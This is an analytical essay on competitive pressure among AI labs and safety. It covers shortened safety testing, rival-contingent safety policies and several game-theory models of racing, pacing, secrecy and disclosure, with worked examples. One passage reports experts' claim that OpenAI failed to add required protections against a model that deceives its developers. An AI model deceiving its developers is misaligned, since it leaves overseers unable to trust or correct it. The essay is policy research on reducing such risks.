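In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). By comparison, GPT-4's testers had six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should become more cautious as its models improved. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that the short deadlines applied to outside groups as well as OpenAI's own staff.

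GPT-4 is an awkward baseline. OpenAI did some of the model's testing before ChatGPT came out, when nobody knew how large the market was. That fits the idea that companies test for less time once they see the demand. But GPT-4 was also a large step up from earlier models, and OpenAI had much less practice at testing then. By 2025 it was releasing smaller improvements more often, and these may need less testing.

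Automation could explain much of the change too. A program can send a model thousands of dangerous requests overnight and have another model grade the answers, which would take people weeks. A few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. It said OpenAI had built a growing set of automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, and that experts would still carry out deeper studies.

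Automation helps less with inventing new attacks, interpreting odd results or fixing the problems that tests find. When GPT-5.2's scores fell on some safety tests, for example, OpenAI had to work out how much of the decline came from grading errors. Suppose a model once needed 25 weeks of testing and automation now does 20 weeks' worth almost instantly. The human testers still need five weeks. If the company allows only one, they lose four fifths of the time they need, even though automation accounts for 20 of the 24 weeks saved.

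The reports don't show how OpenAI divided its time between these kinds of work. The complaints came from testers, who should know whether software had really replaced their earlier work, though people also tend to think their own work deserves more time. OpenAI's testing seems to have become both more efficient and more hurried, in unknown proportions.

A fast process can still hold up a launch, as OpenAI's delay of Astra in August 2026 showed. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* mentions that delay and reports that OpenAI moved biology and cybersecurity specialists into the teams that build its systems. The article's argument for the change is that warnings can be filed with a separate risk team and forgotten. But specialists in a product team may find it harder to argue against that team's launch date.

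### Safety policies that mention rivals

The April 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would remain more protective than the other developer.

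There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If anyone can get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by withholding them, and its filters still inconvenience honest users. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it objected that the government had withdrawn Fable over something weaker models could do.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective still allows a large drop in protection. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 50%. OpenAI could fall to 60% and still be the more protective company, while letting through 40 times as many dangerous requests as before. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. If several labs adopt the same clause, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

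Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the requirement to stop regardless of what other developers did. The revised policy also separated the company's own commitments from measures it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

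Both policies show that competition had become part of the labs' official reasoning about safety, but they don't show that the labs made less effort. OpenAI's clause concerns safeguards and does not change the amount of testing. Anthropic's revision added regular public reports on risk, which take work to produce. Six weeks after giving up its promise to stop, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so the weaker promise did not prevent caution in that case.

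A company can also loosen a policy by interpreting it narrowly. Early in 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to add the required protections against a model that deceives its developers, and OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in this case. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that experts questioned the same protections again that July. The disputes show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a lab is following its own rules, though neither shows that a rival's behavior influenced OpenAI.

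### A race decided by capability minus safety

Since the record is so incomplete, theorists have tried to work out what labs would do if they responded rationally to their incentives. The best-known attempt is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is

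c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. Safety therefore slows a team down by a fixed amount, whatever its capability.

The winner's safety, s, is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If s is 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. The losers' safety makes no difference, because their systems are never used.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that the paper calls *enmity*. A rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster when e = 1, and as good as its own success when e = 0. Enmity need not involve hostility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that it may be low because coming first isn't worth much more than coming second. In that sense it resembles the early-mover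 premium.

Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win with about that probability of avoiding disaster, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

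s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e. If its lead is at least e, it can be completely safe and still win.

For example, let the lead be 0.3 and enmity 0.5:

| Leader's safety | Second team's payoff if it overtakes | Second team's payoff if it doesn't | What the second team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Overtakes |
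| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Has nothing to gain by overtaking |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Stays behind |

The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. It would like to be safer, but the second team is ready to cut its own safety to 0.3 and would win if the leader slowed down at all. With enmity at 1, the same lead would allow a safety level of only 0.3, leaving a 70% chance of disaster.

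### Why knowing more can be dangerous

According to this formula, close races are the most dangerous. If the leader in the example learns from a rival's launch that it is ahead by 0.1 instead of 0.3, it will reduce its safety from 0.6 to 0.2. If it learned that it was further ahead than it thought, it would increase its safety.

To see what information does on average, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. They then compare teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

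| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest in both columns when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. They then have to choose one level of safety for every situation, whereas a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, will take more risk.

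But a lab usually knows a good deal about its own models, so the last two rows are the more realistic comparison. Which of them is safer depends on the column. In the second column, publishing everyone's capabilities makes the race safer because a team can see whether it has a comfortable lead. If teams know only their own capability, a weak team gambles even when its rivals are equally weak.

Having more teams usually makes disaster more likely. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% when everyone's capability is public. One exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

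The model fits a race to a decisive breakthrough better than a series of product launches. In the model, the race has one winner and ends when that team finishes, but a lab that launches a product second can still do well and fix the product later. The model also counts all safety work as slowing a team down, though some of it improves the product. Training with human feedback, for example, made ChatGPT more useful and less likely to produce harmful answers.

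### The number of competitors

The more recent *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how labs divide limited resources, such as staff and computing power, between speed and safety. Speed raises a lab's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous when it does. Armstrong and colleagues' model includes one reason for this kind of effect. A firm's precautions matter only if that firm wins, so a firm with a one-in-ten chance of winning gains much less from them than a firm with a one-in-two chance. Extra speed, meanwhile, helps the firm with the lower chance take the prize from all nine rivals.

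The researchers also find that above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that reaches it first, but the firms race anyway. With fewer firms, reaching AGI is worth the risk to the winner. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so each firm may as well take part and hope to win.

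In the model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend enough of them on precautions. With many firms, the added danger from speed outweighs the added safety. Limiting computing power could therefore backfire in a market with only two or three serious competitors, though the model doesn't show which case applies to the real AI industry.

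Firms in the model can benefit from a credible promise to go slowly, because rivals slow down too if they believe it. By that reasoning, Anthropic gave up something valuable when it withdrew its promise to stop, unless its rivals hadn't believed the promise, in which case it lost little.

### When everyone shares the disaster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also examines why firms would race toward something they expect to be harmful. It adapts the preemption game to a disaster that strikes everyone, including the firm that waited, and calls the conditions where firms still race the "suicide region".

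Write V for the value of AGI, π for the probability that it is safe, D for each firm's loss in a disaster and I for the cost of deploying it. If the AI is safe, the firm that comes second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D, the expected loss from disaster, appears in both. When a firm asks whether it would rather be first or second, it subtracts one payoff from the other, and the disaster cancels out. A firm prefers to be first once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. (The probability of disaster still has some effect, because a firm collects the prize only if its AI is safe.)

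Let AGI be worth 30, with an 80% chance of being safe, a deployment cost of 10 and a 10% share for the second firm:

| | Disaster costs each firm 100 | Disaster costs each firm 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from deploying first | −8.4 | −188.4 |
| Payoff if the rival deploys first | −17.6 | −197.6 |
| Value of AGI above which firms prefer to be first | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Value of AGI above which deploying first is profitable | 41.7 | 291.7 |

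In both columns, a firm is better off by 9.2 if it deploys first, although it expects a loss either way. The suicide region lies between the two values at the bottom of each column. It widens as the disaster gets worse, because the upper limit rises while the lower one stays the same.

The same cancellation would change the worked example of months of testing. In that example, the lab that launches next bears the whole expected loss from its own faults, so it eventually prefers to launch last. If those faults hurt the last lab just as much, launching next would be better at any amount of testing. Both labs would then stop testing entirely, even in a market worth only 5.

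The argument depends on comparing a firm's own deployment with a rival's. If neither firm deploys, both get zero, which is better than anything in the first two rows of the table. The paper assumes that this option is gone once a race is under way. It contrasts this with a model of an earlier stage by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. So the prospect of a large disaster can deter firms that still believe their rivals might hold back.

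A firm's belief that its own AI is safer than its rival's makes the problem worse. Suppose a firm thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first then seems to prevent a tenth of D in expected losses, which is 10 in the first column and 100 in the second. The more such a firm fears a disaster, the more eager it is to deploy first. The paper gives Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of leaders who have justified racing on similar grounds, though at most one of them can be right that his lab is the safest.

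### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that people respond correctly to their incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They recruited participants online, paired them up and told them they were companies in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

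In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. A player also earned points that depended on both choices:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But winners, unlike losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

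Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Even at 90%, taking a small risk could greatly increase a player's expected score. In a nine-round race at that level, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival that always played Safe would win the race, with a 10% chance of losing the prize. That player would earn about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and tying.

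The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played. The findings about competition come from analyses the researchers chose afterward, so they need confirmation.

Most clearly, players copied each other's risk-taking. Among players who had just played Safe and were in an average position, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 84% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

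The experiment provides weaker evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind causes unsafe behavior, than it does that unsafe behavior spreads between rivals. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it 57% of the time. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

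The experiment also can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition, because every participant had a rival. A comparison group playing alone would have helped. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, while the worst failures of a real AI system could hurt people outside the race.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The models did not follow a common strategy, and a model that could recall the rules could not always keep track of the race.

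### When competition rewards reliability

Competition can also push firms to make their products safer, because customers don't like products that embarrass them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build services on it. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency loses money or reputation each time this happens, and it can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training.

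Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. In an example calculated from his formulas, two agencies with fairly similar services each earn 40 before paying for safety training. If one of them reduces its cost per sale from 0.50 to 0.45 by preventing accidents, its profit rises to 51.4 and its rival's falls to 37.4. The agency would pay up to 11.4 for that improvement, even though the two agencies' combined profit rises by only 8.8.

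The company that provides the underlying model may spend too little on safety, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates with them. Tsoy's result is therefore more reassuring about the firms that use AI models than about the labs that make them.

Tsoy's model differs from the racing models in two ways. Safety costs money but doesn't delay a launch, so a careful firm never loses its place, and firms pay for their own accidents. He considers only everyday errors, not catastrophes. Even for these errors, spending more on safety than is best for the industry's profits may not be enough to protect outsiders.

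Both kinds of model can hold for the same lab. Competition could make its chatbot more accurate and less offensive, because customers notice those qualities, while shortening the tests for dangers they don't notice. The browser contest of the 1990s was somewhat similar, with better features in Internet Explorer and weaker security in Windows.

### What buyers can see

Competition rewards safety only if buyers can tell a safer product from a more dangerous one and care about the difference. That varies a great deal with the type of fault:

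| Fault | Who is hurt first | Can buyers compare products? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the buyer's own work | The buyer | Yes, by trying each product |
| Bad advice to a company's customers | The customers, then the company through complaints | Partly, after some months of use |
| Flattery that encourages delusions | A small number of users, slowly | Rarely |
| Help with hacking or a biological attack | Strangers | Hardly at all |

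The first two rows resemble Tsoy's travel agencies. Businesses that buy AI for programming or customer service can test each product on their own tasks before they commit, and can switch if they are dissatisfied. The last two rows involve harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects companies to have the least incentive to invest in safety against such harms.

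Buyers also have trouble detecting rare faults, even those that would harm them. Someone who tries a chatbot 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. If the fault occurs once in a million, the chance is one in 10,000, and a product with ten times fewer such faults would almost always look the same in a trial. The company can see the difference, because a billion conversations would produce about a thousand failures, but it has little reason to advertise them.

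Lawsuits and news reports can make a hidden fault visible to buyers, but only after somebody has been hurt. GPT-5.2's answers about mental health, for example, improved after families sued OpenAI, while its faster version became easier to trick. This pattern is what we would expect if a company worked hardest on the faults people had heard about, though one example can't prove that publicity made the difference.

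Buyers could instead rely on independent evaluators, as car buyers rely on crash tests. But *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that some people distrust AI evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it. Evaluation is also getting harder because the newest models reveal less about how they reach their answers and companies now run thousands of partly independent agents at once. Without ratings that buyers trust, a lab that spends an extra month reducing the risk of a rare disaster will struggle to recover the cost from its customers.

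## Whether secrecy slows a race or speeds it up

Rival labs, like customers, see little of a company's work before it releases a product. In economic theory, *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) found that firms wait longer when they can't see each other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, September 2026) found that hidden progress makes it harder for firms to hold back together. The findings are compatible because the first is about when firms release what they have and the second is about how fast they develop it.

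### Why hidden progress can delay a launch

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's game, two firms work on competing inventions. Each invention improves in random steps that only its owner sees, and staying in the race costs money. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. A better invention earns more, but the firm that patents second always gets less than it would have by going first. Each firm therefore weighs the value of another improvement against the risk that its rival will patent first.

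If progress is public, the firms keep moving earlier to stay ahead of each other, as in the basic preemption game. Secrecy limits how much earlier they move, because neither firm knows whether the other is about to move.

Firms still fear being second when progress is secret. Each firm has a minimum quality at which it would patent, and that minimum falls over time because the firm sees only that its rival hasn't patented yet. The longer this goes on, the more likely it is that the rival's invention is almost good enough for the rival to patent. In a very long secret race, the minimum approaches a low level that Hopenhayn and Squintani can calculate. When progress is public, the firms stop waiting at the latest when the average quality of their two inventions passes that same level, and often earlier.

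OpenAI reportedly released ChatGPT because it worried about being upstaged. That worry looks a little like the fear that builds up in a secret race, although nobody has reported how much OpenAI's executives knew about rival chatbots.

Even with secrecy, the firms eventually become willing to patent sooner than would maximize their combined profits. This is true throughout the race if the quality of the winning invention doesn't affect the loser. Secrecy therefore benefits the firms by slowing them down. Customers may be worse off, because firms that prepare in secret also enter new markets later. For AI, the value of this delay depends on how labs use it. The firms in the game use the time to improve their inventions. A lab could use it to look for faults, but the theory does not imply that it would.

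The evidence from patents is suggestive at best. Patenting in the United States accelerated from the mid-1980s, when industrial espionage was also growing. Mechanical and chemical firms, which can guess fairly well what their competitors might achieve, file more patents than computer and communications firms, but their patents attract fewer citations. Both patterns fit the theory, but patent law also changed in the mid-1980s, and Hopenhayn and Squintani offer their explanation in addition to the legal one.

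### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* begins with a call by Dario Amodei, in September 2026, to slow AI development until safety research and institutions can catch up. It asks whether two profit-seeking firms could do this without a government to make them. The game has four parts:

- *Capability.* Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
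- *Safety threshold.* This is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than the firms can go.
- *Disaster risk.* There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate λ, and permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger until the threshold has caught up.
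- *Profit.* A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns e^(αA − βB) per unit of time. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together.

Pacing means both firms move along the threshold at speed g. Suppose that α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, that the firms discount future profits at a rate r = 3, and that λ is the same however far they go above the threshold. Profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1 if the firms race together, and at half that rate if they pace. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate but brings a disaster risk of λ. If λ is below 0.5, both firms do better by racing, and pacing can't last.

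If λ is above 0.5, both firms would rather pace. But a firm that slows down alone loses 1 from its growth rate, instead of the 0.5 it would lose if its rival slowed down too, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. Until λ reaches 1, the best response to a rival that always races is to race as well. The paper gives an example with the same values of α, β, r and g, but with a risk that grows with distance above the threshold. If the rival never slowed down, a firm with a small lead would earn 0.3448 by racing on and 0.3396 by slowing down until its rival caught up. These amounts, like those below, are lifetime values in multiples of the firm's initial rate of profit.

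| Disaster risk, λ | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

Even when pacing is possible, it may not happen if the firms start too late. Once the more capable firm is far above the threshold, pausing means a long wait with no growth and continuing danger, so it may prefer to keep racing.

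### How much secrecy an agreement can bear

So far, each firm has been able to see how capable the other is. Now suppose that a firm keeps a new AI model hidden for a deployment lag, L, before releasing it. Until the release, the model earns nothing, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival. Two firms have agreed to pace, and each will race forever if it sees the other break the agreement.

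A firm that cheats starts racing immediately. Its rival keeps pacing until it sees the first sign of cheating, after a time L, and then races too. By then the cheat has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can never close because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4. With λ at 0.9, cheating is worth

0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L).

If the rival could see the cheating at once, the lag L would be 0 and cheating would be worth 0.3449, less than pacing. As the lag grows, the value of cheating rises toward 0.4167, which is more than pacing. Cheating and pacing are worth the same when L is about 0.61. At that lag, the cheating firm's lead makes its later profits about 36% higher than if both firms had started racing together.

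With λ at 0.7, cheating is worth 0.4545 − 0.0842e^(−2.2L), and pacing survives only if the lag is at most about 0.20. The same calculation for other levels of risk gives:

| Disaster risk, λ | Value of cheating if the rival sees it at once | Value of cheating if the rival never sees it | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
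| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

The less danger firms see, the more openness they need to keep their agreement. Badly frightened firms will pace themselves even if they can't check on each other, because cheating would put their own profits at too much risk. Moderately worried firms will do so only if they can see each other's work almost immediately. In the game, both firms agree on the size of the danger, but real labs may not. A lab that worries less than its rivals has more to gain from cheating, so they have more reason to insist on inspecting it.

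These lags don't translate easily into calendar time. If a unit of time were a year, the limits would be about seven months for a risk of 0.9 and ten weeks for a risk of 0.7. But the discount rate of 3 would mean that the firms valued a dollar next year at five cents today, which would make them implausibly impatient.

An agreement can withstand more secrecy when safety progresses faster. If the threshold rises at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the longest tolerable lag at a risk of 0.7 increases from 0.20 to 0.55. At a risk of 0.9, there is no longer any limit on the lag.

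Transparency doesn't produce an agreement by itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that both firms may still race, however short the lag, because a firm that expects its rival to race may do best by racing too. A shorter lag only makes it possible for firms to keep any agreement they manage to reach.

In the game, a hidden AI model is also harmless until its release. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that this is not true of real labs. If the danger began during the lag, cheating would be somewhat less attractive, because the firm would take the risk before it earned any profit.

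### When news of a stop travels slowly

Firms may also be unable to tell whether a rival has stopped developing new AI models. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that advance at full speed until they decide to stop. A firm that stops can't restart, and the danger ends once both have stopped.

When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does, so *Racing to Ruin* treats the problem as one of coordination. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes similar arguments that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

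If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they never go too far. At some point, racing on would be a mistake even for a firm whose rival had already stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see it stop and do the same.

If a firm stops and its rival takes time to find out, the firm loses ground while the rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm may be willing to stop, and they can end up racing until a disaster happens. With shorter delays, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

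Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust. Each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops, whatever happens. In one of their examples, a firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. Their formulas give these values for the firm's options, again in multiples of its current rate of profit:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Stop now, if a willing rival also stops now | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed, if a willing rival stops now | Stop first, if a willing rival races until it finds out | Race forever |
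|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.33 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, two willing firms can stop together, because waiting for confirmation would take too long. At an average delay of 1, confirmation comes soon enough that each firm would rather wait for it, so they no longer stop together. Stopping first is still worse than racing forever, so both firms race until disaster. At an average delay of a third, stopping first is better than racing forever, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

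As detection gets faster, early stopping becomes impossible once the average delay falls below about 2.3, then possible again below about 0.56. Even then, the theory guarantees only that two willing firms' chance of racing forever is at most 66% with a delay of a third, and at most 30% with instant detection.

In the example, this reversal happens only if a firm thinks there is between about a 7% and a 12% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Above that range, at least one outcome avoids a race to disaster, whatever the detection speed. The result is therefore not a general argument against telling rivals that a lab has paused.

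The assumption that stopping is permanent also matters, because a lab can resume training whenever it likes. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could restart, the threat of restarting could support an early stop but could also prolong the race.

They also describe a case where more danger makes restraint harder. If a technology remains as dangerous after firms stop as it was when they stopped, stopping only prevents the danger from growing. Firms that already face a high risk of losing everything then have less future profit to protect, so they race for longer.

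### Making firms publish bad news

A firm that discovers a project won't work could save its competitors the trouble of finding out themselves. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2021), in *Negative results in science*, examined what happens when competitors learn of such discoveries. As in the entry game by Chen and colleagues, two firms test a project that may be good or bad, and testing can prove only that it is bad. A firm that finds this proof gives up. But here the first firm to invest in a good project gets the whole reward.

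Firms invest sooner when they know any bad news will be published, for three reasons. Each firm learns from its rival's tests as well as its own, so a lack of bad news reassures it faster. It also expects its rival to invest sooner, which makes it hurry. And it no longer has to wonder whether its rival is waiting because of bad news it has kept secret.

When firms keep bad news private, a rival that does nothing may have quietly given up. A firm that finds itself first has to consider that its lead could be a bad sign, just as an auction winner may worry about having paid more than anyone else thought the item was worth. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, and it makes firms wait until their own tests give them more confidence.

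In one of the paper's examples, the project has a 50% chance of being good, investing costs 70% of the reward, and each firm finds proof that a bad project is bad at a rate of 0.8. If bad news is public, both firms invest at time 0.53 unless one of them has found such proof. If bad news is private, neither invests before 1.06, and a firm that keeps finding nothing has an even chance of waiting beyond 1.68 if its rival hasn't invested by then.

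Disclosure doesn't lead to more bad investments, though. If the project is bad, the chance that somebody invests is 43% with or without disclosure. The firms have more information when bad news is public, but they use it to invest sooner, not to choose better. In this game, a government that worries about failures more than the firms do would prefer secrecy only because it delays failures. If the government cared as much about a harm in ten years as about the same harm today, it would have no preference between secrecy and disclosure.

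The case against disclosure is also weaker when the second firm gets some reward. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore suggest that governments address winner-takes-all competition before regulating transparency. The published version, *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025), adds that policies promoting disclosure equally by all firms may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

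The chatbot market isn't winner-takes-all, since ChatGPT and Gemini both grew in 2025. The bad news in this game also differs from much of what an AI lab would report. In the game, bad news means a project is worthless to whoever invests in it, whereas an AI model that helps hackers may still be very profitable. Learning about that danger might not make a rival give up, but it could make the rival more willing to agree to slow down.

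### What rivals learn, and whether they have an agreement

Firms in Hopenhayn and Squintani's game choose when to patent a result but not how fast to do research, whereas those in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* choose how fast to develop, and release follows automatically after the lag. Secrecy could therefore delay launches and speed up development at the same time. This may have happened in 2026, when labs kept some of their strongest models to themselves while using them to build the next ones.

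The games also differ in what a firm can do when it discovers its rival has moved. A patent ends the race, so no threat of retaliation can discourage a firm from filing one. In a long competition with an agreement, a firm can respond to cheating by racing, and this threat deters cheating better the sooner the firm can detect it.

| What a rival learns | Likely effect without an agreement | Likely effect with an agreement to pace |
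|---|---|---|
| How far a lab has progressed | Earlier launches | Less to gain from cheating |
| That a project would fail | The rival gives up on it | Probably little |
| That no lab has yet found a problem | Earlier investment | Probably little |
| That further progress endangers every lab | More reason to hold back, if the danger is large | The agreement can survive a longer lag |
| That a lab has stopped | The rival may stop too | The rival has less reason to fear being the only one to stop |
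| That demand is very large | Earlier launches and less testing | Unknown |

News of a lab's progress is probably most harmful when no agreement exists, because it alarms rivals without giving them anything to enforce. Armstrong and colleagues showed that learning a rival is close behind can make a leader cut its safety effort. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls this kind of knowledge an information hazard.

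To enforce an agreement, rivals need to know whether a lab has broken it, but not what product the lab is working on or when it plans to launch. An independent evaluator with access to the lab could tell them about violations without revealing those plans. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions METR as an example of an evaluator that could shorten the lag, but it assumes that rivals then see the lab's capability itself. If rivals trust the evaluator, telling them only whether the lab has kept to the agreement might therefore work better than either full secrecy or full publicity.

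No experiment has settled how secrecy would affect real people's behavior in a race. In the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han ran, both players saw the same information on their screens, so it didn't test secrecy.

### What happens when demand is a surprise

All of these games leave out important features of the AI industry. Most have only two firms, while a real agreement would also have to hold when new firms enter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that everyone knows exactly where the safety threshold is and that the firms cannot make it rise faster. For ChatGPT and OpenClaw, the most important omission is a launch that shows everyone the market is far larger than they thought.

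The model by Bobtcheff and colleagues comes closest, since its firms don't know whether a project is good. But the first firm to invest takes everything, so by the time a rival sees it succeed, the rival can no longer profit. In the entry game by Chen and colleagues, a second firm can still profit from what it learns, but the firms face no shared danger and have no agreement to break.

It isn't clear whether a surprise would speed up a race or slow it down. Hopenhayn and Squintani found that stronger patents, which let an inventor keep more of an invention's value, can make firms wait longer. A bigger reward raises both the value of what a firm has now and the value of improving it. Firms wait longer when research is expensive compared with the cost of turning an invention into a product.

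In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a larger market might make no difference. If every profit in the worked example were ten times as large, pacing and cheating would both be worth ten times as much, and the longest tolerable lag would stay the same, because the firms lose only their profits in a disaster. If they also cared about a fixed amount of harm to other people, that harm would matter less relative to larger profits, and cheating would become more tempting.

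A surprise launch could also show that customers pay much more for a slightly better AI model. That would raise α, the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability. In the worked example, raising α from 2 to 2.2 with the risk at 0.9 would reduce the longest tolerable lag from 0.61 to 0.36. Two labs with a lag of 0.5 could keep their agreement before the launch but not after it, even if neither had become more secretive or less worried about disaster.

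## Practices that could slow a race after a launch

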